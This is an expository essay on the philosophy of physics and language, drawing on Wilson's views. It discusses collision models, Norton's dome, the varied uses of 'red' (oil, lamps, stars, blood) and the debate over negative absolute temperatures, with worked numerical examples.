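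In this treatment no part of the ball is rigid, and the physicist has to specify the stress at every point. The single force between the balls now determines only the acceleration of the centre of mass, which is an average over parts that are moving differently.

### Shock, heat and permanent dents

Much more violent impacts defeat the ordinary equations for elastic waves. Strongly compressed material usually carries waves faster, so the back of a wave catches up with its front until the pressure rises almost in a jump. The equation of motion for continuous matter uses the rate at which stress varies from place to place, and at a jump there is no such rate. Engineers therefore treat the shock front as a surface and require mass, momentum and energy to balance across it. The momentum balance gives

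pressure jump = density × speed of the front × change in the material's speed

If one resin ball struck another at 2,000 m/s, the material at the contact would change speed by 1,000 m/s. If the resin had a density of 1,600 kg/m³ and the shock front moved at 4,000 m/s, the pressure would jump by 6.4 GPa. The engineer can calculate this without describing what happens inside the front, just as the coefficient of restitution gives final speeds without describing the contact.

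Damage and heat can matter at lower speeds. Once the material near the contact begins to flow, the force depends on what has already happened to the ball as well as on the compression δ, so a single function of δ can no longer represent it. At the same δ, the force is larger while the balls approach than while they separate, and this difference accounts for some of the lost energy.

In the pool shot with *e* = 0.95, the lost energy is 0.015 joules. If all of it became heat and stayed within 2 mm of the contact, the resin there would warm by about a fifth of a degree. Describing this warming requires temperature, which none of the earlier calculations used. Frémond (2017), in *The Theory*, uses the collision of two balls to illustrate a treatment that combines mechanics with heat.

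How well a ball regains its shape depends on its temperature and how it has been deformed before. Wilson says molecular models often handle these effects better than general principles for continuous matter do.

### The lousy encyclopedia

Wilson calls this "the lousy encyclopedia phenomenon". A reader looks up billiard balls and finds a standard treatment, but for a hard case she has to abandon it for an entry built on different concepts, which has hard cases of its own. Worse, Wilson says, the references often lead back to a treatment she has already abandoned.

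An encyclopedia that covered the pool shot might contain these entries:

| Entry | What the reader can learn | Where she has to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid balls | Speeds after two balls collide | Elastic contact, for the force or for three balls |
| Elastic contact | Force, duration and flattening | Waves, for long bodies or very short times |
| Waves | Stress at each point and leftover vibration | Shock fronts, for violent impacts; molecules, for heat and damage |
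| Shock fronts | Pressure and heating across the front | Waves, for the material on either side |
| Molecules | How material stores energy and regains its shape | Rigid balls, for the air that carries the heat away |

The last line brings back rigid balls, even though they could not explain the force in a collision. A warm ball loses heat to the surrounding air, and the simplest theory of how a gas carries heat treats its molecules as tiny rigid balls with *e* = 1.

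This kind of circle does not make the reasoning circular, because the second set of rigid balls consists of air molecules, not pool balls. But it does mean that the entries cannot be put in a simple order, with each resting on the next until one needs no support. Molecules are no more rigid than pool balls, and explaining why they bounce requires going beyond classical mechanics.

To explain this, Wilson recommends viewing classical mechanics as a "reduced variable" covering of quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics governs how a pool ball's atoms hold together and resist compression. Each treatment of the collision describes the ball with fewer variables, as the gunner does when he describes a cannonball with six numbers. One speed per ball is enough to predict the outcome of a gentle collision. To calculate the force, the physicist adds the compression δ. Describing waves requires a stress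 at every point, and describing heat requires a temperature.

If that is right, the circles are no surprise. A reader of an atlas who keeps turning to the next sheet east eventually comes back to the first. On Wilson's view the treatments of the collision fit together because they all cover the same quantum world, and the search for a classical theory beneath them all is a mistake. (Whether he can still call himself a realist about the separate treatments is a further question.)

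The philosopher Erik Curiel finds more unity in Newton's laws than Wilson does. Curiel (2014) sent his objections to a reading group that was about to discuss another of Wilson's essays on classical mechanics. He complained that Wilson had ignored Newton's own version of the second law, which relates the change in a body's motion to an impulse. This version can consistently handle point particles that collide without rebounding, whereas F = ma cannot.

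The pool shot partly supports his view. The impulse equals the change in momentum whether the force is an instantaneous blow or lasts 0.32 milliseconds, so Newton's law applies unchanged to both treatments. But the law does not determine the value of *e*, which of the two outcomes occurs for three rigid balls, or how long the contact lasts. The treatments supply that information using incompatible assumptions about the balls.

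### A particle that may or may not move

Norton's dome, on which a resting particle may start to slide at any moment without a cause, raises the same dispute in a sharper form. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, defines the shape by how far the surface has dropped at a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface:

*h* = (2/3*g*) *r*^(3/2)

The slope is then √*r*/*g*. Gravity pulls a particle of unit mass along the surface with a force of *g* times the slope, so the equation of motion is

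d²*r*/d*t*² = √*r*

This allows permanent rest at the top. It also allows the delayed slide *r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144, because its acceleration, (*t* − *T*)²/12, equals the square root of *r*.

Running the motion backwards makes this easier to accept. If someone pushes a particle up the dome from *r* = 1 at a speed of 1.155 (in the same units), it reaches the top after 3.46 units of time and stops. On an ordinary rounded hill, a particle with just enough speed to reach the top would keep slowing down and never arrive. Newton's laws allow the reverse of any frictionless motion, so a particle that can come to rest at the top of the dome in a finite time can also start moving from rest there.

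The equation of motion is guaranteed to have a single solution when the force satisfies a Lipschitz condition. This requires a fixed number *K* such that the forces at two nearby points never differ by more than *K* times the distance between them. Near the top of the dome, no such number exists. At *r* = 0.0001 the force is 100 times the distance from the top, and at *r* = 0.00000001 it is 10,000 times. *Indeterminism, Asymptotic Reasoning, and Time Irreversibility in Classical Physics* (Korolev, 2007) traces the extra solutions to this failure. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (Vanpoucke and Wenmackers, 2020) describes a family of such mounds, due to the philosopher David Malament, in which the force grows as *r* to any power between 0 and 1.

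Wilson replies that Norton mistook a gap in one fragment of mechanics, the one that deals with rigid bodies under perfect constraints, for a fact about bodies. *Wilson on the Missing Physics* explains that Wilson thinks this fragment has "descriptive holes", situations for which it lacks the necessary physics, as do the mechanics of point particles and of continuous matter. Physicists usually fill a hole in one fragment by moving to another. Wilson places the trouble with the dome in the division between active forces, such as gravity, and the forces that a surface supplies to keep a body on it. Point-particle mechanics has no such division.

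A commenter on the same page objects that a block on a hemisphere involves the same division, yet its equation has only one solution, so constraints alone do not produce Norton's result. Norton also imagines a case with no surface, a ball of positive charge whose density is proportional to 1/√*r*. The charge within a distance *r* of the centre grows as *r*^(5/2), and dividing by *r*² gives an outward force on a test charge proportional to √*r*. The equation of motion and its extra solutions are the same as before. Both points count against Wilson's specific account of where the indeterminism enters. His broader claim about holes may survive, because this example places a point particle inside perfectly continuous charge of infinite density at the centre, and real charge comes in separate particles.

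Norton rejects the charge that he relies on an incomplete version of Newtonian physics. The dome obeys Newton's three laws, and he thinks physicists who expected those laws to be deterministic were mistaken. Anyone who wants to exclude the dome would have to add a fourth law, which would need to require determinism and also specify which of the permitted motions occurs.

Norton allows that physicists often discard solutions, and uses a bouncing ball to show when this is justified. If a ball hits a hard floor and loses no energy, its speed is the same before and after, but this would also be true if it passed straight through the floor. Physicists discard the solution in which the ball passes through because they know independently that floors are solid. Norton argues that nobody has such knowledge about the dome, because it exists only within the theory.

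Norton also points out that the forces supporting a perfectly rigid beam can be indeterminate, while those supporting a slightly elastic one are not. He concludes that the rigid beam is a legitimate Newtonian system with properties of its own. The example seems to support Wilson more, since an engineer facing the same problem with a rigid four-legged table does not conclude that the actual loads are indeterminate.

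Norton can accept this about tables, since he is asking what Newtonian theory implies, not what objects do. His disagreement with Wilson then depends on whether there is a single Newtonian theory. Norton thinks physicists have defined it by the three laws for most of its history. Wilson thinks there is no single way the world could be that would make "classical mechanics" true, so the question of whether classical mechanics is deterministic has no answer. Neither expects to see a particle behave like this, and Norton notes that quantum mechanics would prevent anyone from placing it exactly at the top and exactly at rest.

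## Red surfaces, liquids, lamps and stars

Brandom lists "red" with "weight" and "hardness" among the concepts that philosophers traditionally considered simple but in which Wilson finds an internal structure. "Red" looks like a poor candidate for Wilson's account because children learn the word from tomatoes and fire engines, without instruments or formulas.

The classical picture is also most persuasive for colours. According to Milkov, Wilson's main example of a classical thinker is the Bertrand Russell of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), who believed that people can completely grasp universals, the properties that many things share. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston (1992) describes later philosophers with a similar view of colour, who think a property deserves to be called a colour only if visual experience wholly reveals its nature. If they are right, anyone who has seen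 a ripe tomato in good light already knows what it takes for anything anywhere to be red.

### Wilson's ruby

Whiting retells Wilson's example of rubies, which owe their colour to scattered impurities. Wilson imagines a cold, dim planet where the crystals shift slightly, so that stones that would look red on Earth strongly reflect the green part of the weak sunlight. One could call these stones red, as people call roses red in the dark. One could also call them green, because they look green on that planet, or deny that they have any fixed colour. Wilson thinks that nothing people learned when they learned "red" favours one answer over the others. He accepts, as Milkov notes, that the word usually works well, and claims only that it stops working in delicate cases.

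Whiting replies that the classical picture can accommodate such examples. If the new use of "red" fits the established understanding, the content has not changed. If it does not, the word has acquired a new meaning. He finds no argument against this reply in Wilson's book. The reply can be made about any such example, but it gives no way to tell which of the two has happened, and the people looking at the stones still have to decide what to call them.

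The chemistry of the example is reasonable. LibreTexts' *The Colors of Rubies and Emeralds* explains that replacing one per cent of the aluminium in colourless corundum with chromium produces red ruby, while the same replacement in colourless beryl produces green emerald. *Why are rubies red and emeralds green?* (Freedman, 2025) makes the same comparison for general readers. Chromium can therefore produce either colour, depending on the crystal around it. Strong heating moves a ruby's atoms apart and turns it greenish until it cools. Real rubies therefore do change colour with temperature, though with heat rather than cold.

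Wilson told Marshall that optics is full of "referential surprises", in which a way of reasoning seems to depend on one physical condition but turns out to depend on another. Some examples that don't involve alien planets are pumpkin seed oil, street lamps, stars and blood.

### From light to a colour judgement

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the light that falls on it and on its reflectance, the fraction it sends back at each wavelength. The retina has three types of cone cell, which are most sensitive at about 440, 540 and 570 nanometres (nm). Each type adds up the light across the spectrum:

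cone response = sum over wavelengths of (illumination × reflectance × sensitivity of the cone)

The eye reduces a spectrum to three numbers. A surface usually looks red when its light excites the long-wave cones and middle-wave cones in a much higher ratio than light from a nearby white object does.

Suppose a red cloth reflects 4 per cent of the light at 530 nm and 60 per cent at 650 nm. The ratio of energy at 650 nm to energy at 530 nm is about 0.87 in sunlight, so it is 0.87 × 60/4, or about 13, in the light the cloth reflects. For an old-fashioned filament bulb at 2,800 kelvin (K), the ratio is 2.16 in the bulb's light and 32 in the light the cloth reflects. White paper reflects all wavelengths about equally, so the ratio in its reflected light is 0.87 in sunlight and 2.16 under the bulb. The cloth's ratio is therefore 15 times the paper's in both lights.

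Such comparisons help explain colour constancy. Tomatoes look red and lemons look yellow throughout the day, although the light they reflect changes constantly (Mizrahi 2022), so people can call a cloth red without mentioning the light.

People also use the word "red" for things they do not judge by reflected daylight. They judge wine by the light that passes through a glass of it, and a traffic light by the light it emits when it is on. An unlit signal may look almost black, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is not red.

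### Pumpkin seed oil in a bottle and on a plate

Pumpkin seed oil looks red in the bottle and green on a plate. Scientific American's *Traffic Light on a Spoon* reports research at the University of Ljubljana that traces the difference to the thickness of the oil. A layer less than 0.7 mm thick looks bright green, and a thicker one looks bright red.

The oil absorbs most visible light but lets through a wide band of wavelengths around 520 nm, which is green, and a narrow band around 650 nm, which is red. It absorbs the green band more strongly than the red. Each extra layer of oil removes the same fraction of whatever light is left, so the light that gets through a thickness *d* is

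*I*(*d*) = *I*(0) × e^(−*ad*)

where *a* is larger for wavelengths that the oil absorbs more strongly.

Suppose the green band is three times as wide as the red. The eye is about 6.6 times as sensitive at 520 nm as at 650 nm, so in an extremely thin layer the green band counts about 20 times as much as the red. Let *a* be 4.3 per millimetre for green and 0.05 per millimetre for red.

| Thickness of oil | Strength of green | Strength of red | Green divided by red |
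|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 13.0 | 1.00 | 13 |
| 0.7 mm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 mm | 0.004 | 0.90 | 1/250 |

These absorption figures are invented to put the changeover at 0.7 mm, and a proper calculation would use all three types of cone. But they show how an advantage of 20 to 1 can disappear within a millimetre. Diluting the oil with a clear liquid has the same effect as thinning the layer, because absorption depends only on the number of absorbing molecules in the light's path.

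For most liquids, thickness changes how deep and bright the colour looks but not whether it is red or green, so people have had no reason to specify a thickness. Someone who hears that a wine is red can infer that a spill will leave a red or pink stain. Someone who hears that this oil is red would be wrong to infer the same about a smear of it, which is green. Earlier descriptions of the oil ranged from dark green to dark reddish brown.

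A cook who has seen the oil only in the bottle may call it red, while a diner who has seen it only on the plate may call it green. This path dependence is mild, because once both have seen the oil in both places, they disagree only about which colour belongs to the oil itself, and few people would think that question worth pursuing.

### A red cloth under a sodium lamp

A low-pressure sodium lamp, long common in street lighting, emits nearly all its visible light at almost a single wavelength. Scientific American's *Causes of Color* (1980) gives the energies of the two lowest excited states of a sodium atom as 2.103 and 2.105 electronvolts above its resting state. When the atom falls back to its resting state, it releases that energy as light. Dividing 1,240 by the energy in electronvolts gives the wavelength in nanometres, 589.6 for the lower state and 589.1 for the higher.

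Suppose the red cloth reflects 10 per cent of the light at 589 nm. Now put it next to a green cloth that reflects 15 per cent at 530 nm, 5 per cent at 650 nm and also 10 per cent at 589 nm. In daylight, anyone with normal sight can tell them apart. Under the lamp, both send back a tenth of the same yellow light, so they look identical. Comparing them with white paper does not help, because the paper sends back the same wavelength and merely more of it. The red cloth has no long-wave light to reflect. (Some fluorescent dyes absorb yellow light and give out red, so the example needs an ordinary dye.)

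Most people would say that the cloth is still red and that the lamp hides its colour. They treat its appearance in daylight as the standard, but they do not do this for every object. The gemstone alexandrite, which also contains chromium, looks red by candlelight and blue-green in sunlight. It lets through both red and blue-green light, and the lighting determines which dominates, much as thickness does in the oil. The ratio of light at 650 nm to light at 530 nm is about 2.5 times as high from a filament bulb as from sunlight.

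Jewellers describe alexandrite as a stone that changes colour, not as a blue-green stone that only looks red by candlelight. This is probably because people can still tell red things from green things by candlelight, unlike under a sodium lamp, so they have no reason to discount what they see.

### A red giant and a white bulb

Astronomers use "red giant" for large stars with relatively cool surfaces, at about 3,500 K. A hot body glows most strongly at a wavelength of 2,898 micrometres divided by its temperature in kelvin. For such a star this is 0.83 micrometres, which is infrared. Its visible light is a broad mixture of wavelengths. The table gives the energy at each wavelength as a multiple of that at 530 nm, treating the Sun, the star and the bulb as ideal glowing bodies. The cloth also reflects 4 per cent of the light at 450 nm.

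| Light from | 450 nm (blue) | 530 nm (green) | 650 nm (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.98 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A star at 3,500 K | 0.57 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A filament bulb at 2,800 K | 0.40 | 1 | 2.2 |
| The red cloth in sunlight | 0.98 | 1 | 13 |

Although gases in a real star's atmosphere absorb some of its light, the starlight still contains far more green, relative to red, than the light from the cloth. Such a star looks orange to the naked eye. The bulb's light is redder than the star's, judged by the ratio of green to red, yet people call it white or slightly yellow.

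In "red giant", then, "red" describes the star's colour relative to other stars, and implies that its surface is cooler than that of a yellow or blue star. The same inference fails for a red neon sign, whose colour depends on the energy levels of neon atoms, not on the tube's temperature. Inferences from coloured lamps can also fail for the star. A white shirt looks red under a red stage light, but on a planet orbiting a red giant it would probably look white to someone whose eyes had adjusted, as it does under the bulb.

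### Blood under a microscope

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the philosopher John Locke reported that blood looks red throughout to the naked eye, but under a good microscope shows only a few red globules in a clear liquid. He added that nobody knew how the globules would look through a microscope a thousand times more powerful.

The same law of absorption answers his question. A red blood cell is about 2 micrometres thick. Its haemoglobin absorbs about 70 per cent of violet light at 415 nm, but only about 12 per cent of green light at 540 nm and hardly any red, so a single cell looks pale yellow. In a layer of blood 1 mm thick, haemoglobin absorbs nearly all the green light but lets through about 80 per cent of the red at 650 nm, if we ignore scattering.

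Magnification lets the viewer see light that has come through one blood cell instead of hundreds, without itself altering the colour. Blood differs from red wax, which is red in every part down to quite small crumbs. Scientific American describes blood as keeping its hue, crimson when pure and pale red when diluted, which is a fair description of blood in a glass but not of a single cell.

### Red as a type of reflectance

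Some thinkers have concluded from the science of colour that nothing is really red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that major physicists have denied that objects have the colours people naturally take them to have. For Johnston, whether anything is red depends on which ordinary beliefs about colour an object must satisfy to count as red. If it had to satisfy all of them, including the belief that experience wholly reveals the nature of colour, nothing would be red. People can still truly call tomatoes red if they give up some of those beliefs.

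One way to do this is to identify red with a type of reflectance. On this theory, which the philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert defend, scientists discover what red is, just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. The theory explains why the cloth stays red under the sodium lamp, since its reflectance has not changed. Wilson's stones do change reflectance, so on this theory they are green for as long as they stay cold. This is a worked-out version of Whiting's point that a content might settle a case that speakers find baffling.

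The type has to be broad, because two red dyes can reflect different fractions of the light at many wavelengths and still match in daylight, and the theory has to count both as red. No simple physical feature separates all such reflectances from the rest. They are grouped by their effect on human cones, so the theory has to refer to the eye to specify the type, even though a surface's reflectance does not depend on anyone looking at it.

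Pumpkin seed oil is a harder case because a thin layer of it over a white plate has a different reflectance from a thick one. The theory can therefore assign a colour to each layer but not to the oil. Similarly, it can classify a drop of blood as red and a single blood cell as yellowish, but it does not determine which of them "blood is red" describes.

A star or a traffic light is harder still to explain, because its colour doesn't depend on the light it reflects. Byrne and Hilbert therefore adopted a broader quantity, the ratio of the light leaving an object, whether reflected, transmitted or emitted, to the light falling on it. For cloth, this ratio is the reflectance. For a lamp, it changes whenever someone opens the curtains, although the lamp stays the same. The revised theory covers more cases but lacks much of the stability that made reflectance attractive.

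### Red as a relation to viewers

The other main reply is that redness is a relation. An object is red to certain viewers in certain conditions, much as a food is poisonous to some animals at some doses. Cohen defends this view in his book *The Red and the Real*.

Supporters of the relational theory rely on differences between people who all have normal sight. *Perceptual Variation and Structuralism* describes a test in which people turn a knob until an image on a screen looks pure yellow, with no trace of red or green. Each person reliably returns to the same setting, but different people choose different ones. There seems to be no good reason to say that only one of them sees yellow correctly. A relational theory can accept all the settings, because each image is pure yellow to the person who chose it.

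| Case | If red is a type of reflectance | If red is a relation to viewers in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth under a sodium lamp | Red, though it does not look it | Red to viewers in daylight, not under the lamp |
| Wilson's stones | Green while they are cold | Green to viewers there, red to viewers on Earth |
| Pumpkin seed oil | A colour for each layer, none for the oil | Green on a plate, red in a bottle |
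| Blood | The drop is red, the single cell yellowish | Red to the naked eye, yellowish when magnified |
| Giant star | No answer without the broader ratio | Orange to people on Earth |

The relational theory describes every case, but it seems to make mistakes about colour too rare. Suppose a tailor chooses thread under a sodium lamp, takes it for grey, and finds the next morning that it is red. He would say he had been wrong. According to the theory, the thread was not red to him under the lamp. Cohen's side can answer that the tailor was wrong about how the thread would look in daylight, which is what he cared about. This answer seems right, but it relies on the daylight standard again.

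Mizrahi takes a position between the two theories, holding that colours depend on the illumination but are still objective, intrinsic properties of surfaces. On this view, the cloth's colour does not depend on who is looking. But the theory is about surfaces and does not specify how thick a layer of oil has to be.

People also call a thing red without naming viewers or conditions. Defenders of the relational theory then have to supply the conditions, which are daylight for cloth, an ordinary glassful for wine and the power switched on for a lamp, perhaps by claiming that context fixes what "red" means on each occasion. These are the same standards that divided the uses of the word. The theory gives them a common form, but people still have to learn them one at a time.

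It also does not account for how astronomers use the word. Few people looking at a 3,500 K star would pick a red paint to match it, and an astronomer can classify a star as a red giant from instrument readings even if it is too faint for anyone to see.

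## Negative absolute temperatures

Wilson told Marshall that "temperature", along with "force" and "cause", is a prime example of a word whose relation to the world depends on where people apply it, even though temperature seems far better defined than colour. He was thinking of models that join several scales, not the dispute over whether an absolute temperature can be negative. That dispute is a good addition to his examples because the physicists on each side wrote down exact definitions and calculated what follows from them.

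An absolute temperature is the number of kelvins above absolute zero, which is −273 °C. A freezer at −18 °C is at 255 K, and nothing in ordinary life gets below zero on this scale.

### What ordinary use ties together

People who call one thing hotter than another rely on several facts that normally go together:

- A thermometer left in contact with the hotter thing settles at a higher reading.
- Heat flows from the hotter thing to the colder one when they touch.
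- The molecules of a hotter gas have more kinetic energy on average. For a gas of single atoms the average is (3/2)*kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.
- The temperature *T* satisfies 1/*T* = ∂*S*/∂*E*, where *S* is the entropy and *E* the energy.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a given energy. If there are *W* of them, *S* = *k* ln *W*. By the formula for *T*, a body gains 1/*T* units of entropy for each joule it receives, so a hot body gains less than a cold one. When one joule passes from a block at 400 K to a block at 300 K, the first loses 1/400 J/K of entropy and the second gains 1/300 J/K. Heat flows in this direction because the total entropy rises, which means the blocks have more possible arrangements after the transfer.

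In *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021) complain that many people, including writers of good books on the philosophy of science, equate temperature with average kinetic energy. They regard the formula involving entropy as the more general link between heat and mechanics. But entropy has its own difficulties, and they quote the physicist Clifford Truesdell's remark that "Entropy, like force, is an undefined object".

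In a gas, a liquid or an ordinary solid, the molecules' kinetic energy has no upper limit, so more energy always gives them more ways to share it. Entropy therefore rises with energy, and *T* is positive. This can change when a system has a maximum energy.

### Spins with two energy levels

Suppose each of *N* atoms has a spin, a tiny magnet that can be in a lower level with zero energy or an upper level with energy ε. With four spins, there is one way to have none in the upper level, four ways to have one, six to have two, four to have three and one to have all four. Once half the spins are in the upper level, adding energy reduces the number of possible arrangements.

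For a large number of spins, with *N*₀ in the lower level and *N*₁ in the upper, Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, derive

1/*T* = (*k*/ε) ln(*N*₀/*N*₁)

If ε/*k* is 1 K and three quarters of the spins are in the upper level, then *T* = (1 K)/ln(1/3), or about −0.91 K.

| Share of spins in the upper level | Temperature |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.46 K |
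| 25 per cent | 0.91 K |
| 49 per cent | 25 K |
| 50 per cent | Infinite |
| 51 per cent | −25 K |
| 75 per cent | −0.91 K |
| 90 per cent | −0.46 K |

The spins at −0.91 K are hotter than anything at a positive temperature. If one spin drops to the lower level and passes its energy to a gas at 300 K, the entropy of the spins rises by *k* ln 3, or 1.10*k*, and the entropy of the gas rises by 0.003*k*. Heat flows from the spins to the gas because both entropies rise. It would flow the same way to any gas at a positive temperature, because such a gas gains entropy when it receives energy.

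Spins at −0.46 K are hotter still, because a spin that drops to its lower energy level there adds 2.20*k* of entropy, while the spins at −0.91 K lose only 1.10*k* by absorbing the energy. From coldest to hottest, temperatures therefore run from just above zero up to infinity, then from minus infinity up to just below zero. A scale based on −1/*T* would rise smoothly, because the jump from infinity to minus infinity comes from the historical choice of *T* as the scale.

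### The experiments

In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound inverted the nuclear spins in a crystal of lithium fluoride. A nucleus has less energy when it points along a magnetic field than against it. The experimenters reversed the field faster than the nuclei could turn, so the majority that had pointed along the field now pointed against it. These spins share energy with one another in a small fraction of a second but take minutes to exchange it with the crystal's vibrating atoms. The experimenters therefore had time to watch the spins lose energy, reach equal numbers pointing each way, and return to the temperature of the crystal.

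For fluorine nuclei in a field of 0.6 tesla, as in such an experiment, ε/*k* is about 0.0012 K, so at 300 K the lower level holds only about two more spins per million than the upper. Swapping the two populations gives the spins a temperature of −300 K. The crystal's atoms keep vibrating as they do at room temperature, so an ordinary thermometer pressed against the crystal still reads about 300 K. A gas thermometer could never show a negative reading. If it exchanged energy with the spins alone, it would warm until both were at the same positive temperature.

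Inverting moving atoms is harder, because kinetic energy in free space has no upper limit. In *Negative Absolute Temperature for Motional Degrees of Freedom* (2012, published in Science in 2013), Braun, Ronzheimer and colleagues imposed a limit with an optical lattice, a grid of laser light. An atom that stays in the lattice's lowest energy band can have only so much kinetic energy. The atoms' interaction energy and their potential energy in the trap also needed upper limits, so the group made the atoms attract each other and replaced the trap with a potential that pushed them outwards.

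The group started with about 110,000 potassium atoms at a positive temperature and made the lattice so deep that the atoms could hardly move between sites. While the atoms were stuck, the group used a magnetic field to make them attract instead of repel each other, and weakened the trap until the net force on the atoms pointed outward. They then made the lattice shallower and photographed the cloud 7 milliseconds after releasing it. Most atoms had collected near the highest kinetic energy the band allowed.

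The distribution of energies closely fitted a thermal distribution with *T* = −2.2*J*/*k*, where *J* is the energy associated with hopping between neighbouring sites. A comparison run without the reversal gave +2.7*J*/*k*. Under the best conditions, the atoms' wave-like coherence lasted more than 600 milliseconds and decayed about as fast as it did at positive temperature. This makes it hard to argue that the negative-temperature cloud was merely collapsing. The result also shows that temperature differs from average kinetic energy, which was positive and unusually high in that cloud.

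### A different way to count

Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, which Nature Physics published in revised form in 2014, accepted the measurements but denied that they showed a negative absolute temperature. They blamed the definition of entropy. If ω(*E*) is the number of states per unit of energy near *E*, and Ω(*E*) is the number of states with energy *E* or less, two definitions are possible:

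Boltzmann entropy = *k* ln ω(*E*), up to a constant

Gibbs entropy = *k* ln Ω(*E*)

With four spins, the number of states at each successive energy is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, but the number at or below each energy is 1, 5, 11, 15 and 16. This cumulative number never falls, so the Gibbs temperature is never negative.

For most large systems, the Boltzmann and Gibbs temperatures are practically the same. The energy of a gas of *N* atoms is (3*N*/2 − 1)*kT* with the Boltzmann temperature and (3*N*/2)*kT* with the Gibbs temperature. With ten atoms the factors are 14 and 15, but with 10²³ atoms the difference is too small to measure. For 100 spins with a quarter in the upper level, both temperatures are about 0.9 K, but with three quarters there, the Boltzmann temperature is about −0.9 K and the Gibbs temperature is millions of kelvin.

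Dunkel and Hilbert's main argument concerns the consistency of two ways to calculate the pressure a system exerts, which should agree. The thermodynamic calculation uses how the system's entropy changes with its volume, and the mechanical one uses how its energy changes when a wall moves. Dunkel and Hilbert test this on a single quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length *L*, whose allowed energies are *an*²/*L*² for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with *a* a constant. If the wall moves outward, the energy falls, so the particle pushes on the wall with a force of 2*E*/*L*.

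The number of states up to energy *E* is *n* = *L*√(*E*/*a*). The Gibbs definition gives *kT* = 2*E* and a force of 2*E*/*L*, which is correct. The number of states per unit of energy, *L*/(2√(*aE*)), falls as *E* rises, so the Boltzmann definition gives *kT* = −2*E* and a force of −2*E*/*L*, as if the particle pulled the wall inwards. This negative temperature is an artefact, because the particle has no highest energy and no inverted population.

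They also explain why Braun's group found a negative number. The group fitted a curve to the energies of single atoms, which gives the Boltzmann temperature whether or not that is the right temperature for the whole gas. Strictly speaking, an isolated gas thermometer measures the Gibbs temperature.

### The replies

Frenkel and Warren set small systems aside, arguing that Gibbs himself had not expected thermodynamics to apply to them. They asked what happens when two large systems exchange energy. The number of states of the pair is ω₁(*E*₁) × ω₂(*E*₂), and the pair settles at the division of energy that makes this product largest. At that division, ln ω changes at the same rate with energy in both systems, so their Boltzmann temperatures are equal. States of lower energy don't affect this result, because a system with a fixed energy never occupies them.

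The Gibbs temperature fails this test for inverted spins. If a gas had exactly the same Gibbs temperature as the spins, heat would still flow from the spins to the gas. Frenkel and Warren also prove that the Boltzmann entropy passes Dunkel and Hilbert's own consistency test in the limit of very many particles.

Schneider, Mandt and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the cold-atom experiment, argue from symmetry in *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"* (2014). They consider any system with a limited range of energies at a positive temperature, and reverse the sign of every energy without changing the state. If the entropy stays the same, ∂*S*/∂*E* changes sign, and so does *T*. Any proof that thermodynamics works for the original system then carries over to the reversed one. They add that one could equally well count states from the top down,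 which would make every temperature negative.

Dunkel and Hilbert had already rejected such symmetry because only the lowest state can absorb a photon, which lets an experimenter tell it from the highest. But the Boltzmann temperature also distinguishes the two states, by its sign.

Schneider and colleagues grant that the Gibbs definition has advantages for small isolated systems, but they describe a case where it predicts the wrong direction of heat flow for large ones. An inverted system has a finite Gibbs temperature, yet it would lose energy to a surrounding bath at infinite temperature.

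Hilbert, Hänggi and Dunkel (2014), in *Thermodynamic laws in isolated systems*, responded by no longer inferring the direction of heat flow from temperature. They showed that no proposed definition of temperature predicts this direction correctly in every case. In one example, a system with a Boltzmann temperature of 6 units gains energy on contact with one at 5 units. The formulas they use for these two systems would fit one gas atom moving in three dimensions and two atoms moving in a plane. With billions of atoms in each system, the Boltzmann temperature would almost always predict the direction correctly, so the example does little to support using the Gibbs definition for crystals.

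Their own calculations also show a weakness of the Gibbs temperature in systems with a maximum energy. They want each part of a system in equilibrium to have, on average, the temperature of the whole. The Gibbs temperature meets this condition for ordinary systems of any size, but in their model with an energy limit, the parts are colder than the whole at high energies. The difference is extreme for inverted spins. Two identical samples of 100 spins, each three quarters inverted, have Gibbs temperatures of millions of kelvin. Treated as one sample of 200 spins, they have a Gibbs temperature of trillions of kelvin, although neither has gained energy.

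Hilbert and colleagues have a better argument: they know of no real system with a strict upper limit on its energy, and they regard models with such a limit as simplified versions of models without one. The potassium atoms could in principle enter higher bands, and the nuclei in lithium fluoride belong to atoms that can move faster. If one includes these possibilities, entropy rises with energy again. The limit comes from leaving them out, which works only while the spins or atoms are nearly cut off from everything else. But physicists also treat nuclear spins as a separate system when they assign them a positive temperature different from the crystal's, so this objection would count against those temperatures too.

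### Engines and later positions

The two sides also disagree about heat engines. The maximum efficiency of an engine running between a hot and a cold reservoir is 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot), which is 2 when the cold reservoir is at 0.91 K and the hot one, made of inverted spins, is at −0.91 K. Frenkel and Warren explain that the efficiency exceeds 1 because the engine takes heat from both reservoirs. For each joule from the spins, it takes another from the cold reservoir and delivers two joules of work. It cannot run for ever, because inverting the spins requires work. Dunkel and Hilbert think that quoting such efficiencies is misleading, because switching between normal and inverted states requires abrupt changes that are not part of the standard cycle.

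On a third view, inverted states have no temperature at all, positive or negative. Guo (2019), in *Negative Absolute Temperatures*, cites Henning Struchtrup's analysis of these states as unstable and argues that a system cannot reach them by reversible steps. Everyone agrees that they are unstable in contact with ordinary matter, since inverted spins should lose energy to a normal crystal. But the cold-atom experiment suggests that an isolated cloud in an inverted state can be as stable as its positive-temperature counterpart.

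Baldovin and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2021 and sided with Boltzmann, mainly because his definition directly explains why systems in equilibrium share a temperature. *An Extended Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025) also uses the Boltzmann definition but notes that it is not the only one. In *Work extraction from a single negative-temperature bath*, Bauer (2026) accepts negative temperatures but describes a "vivid debate" about whether they exist in stable systems.

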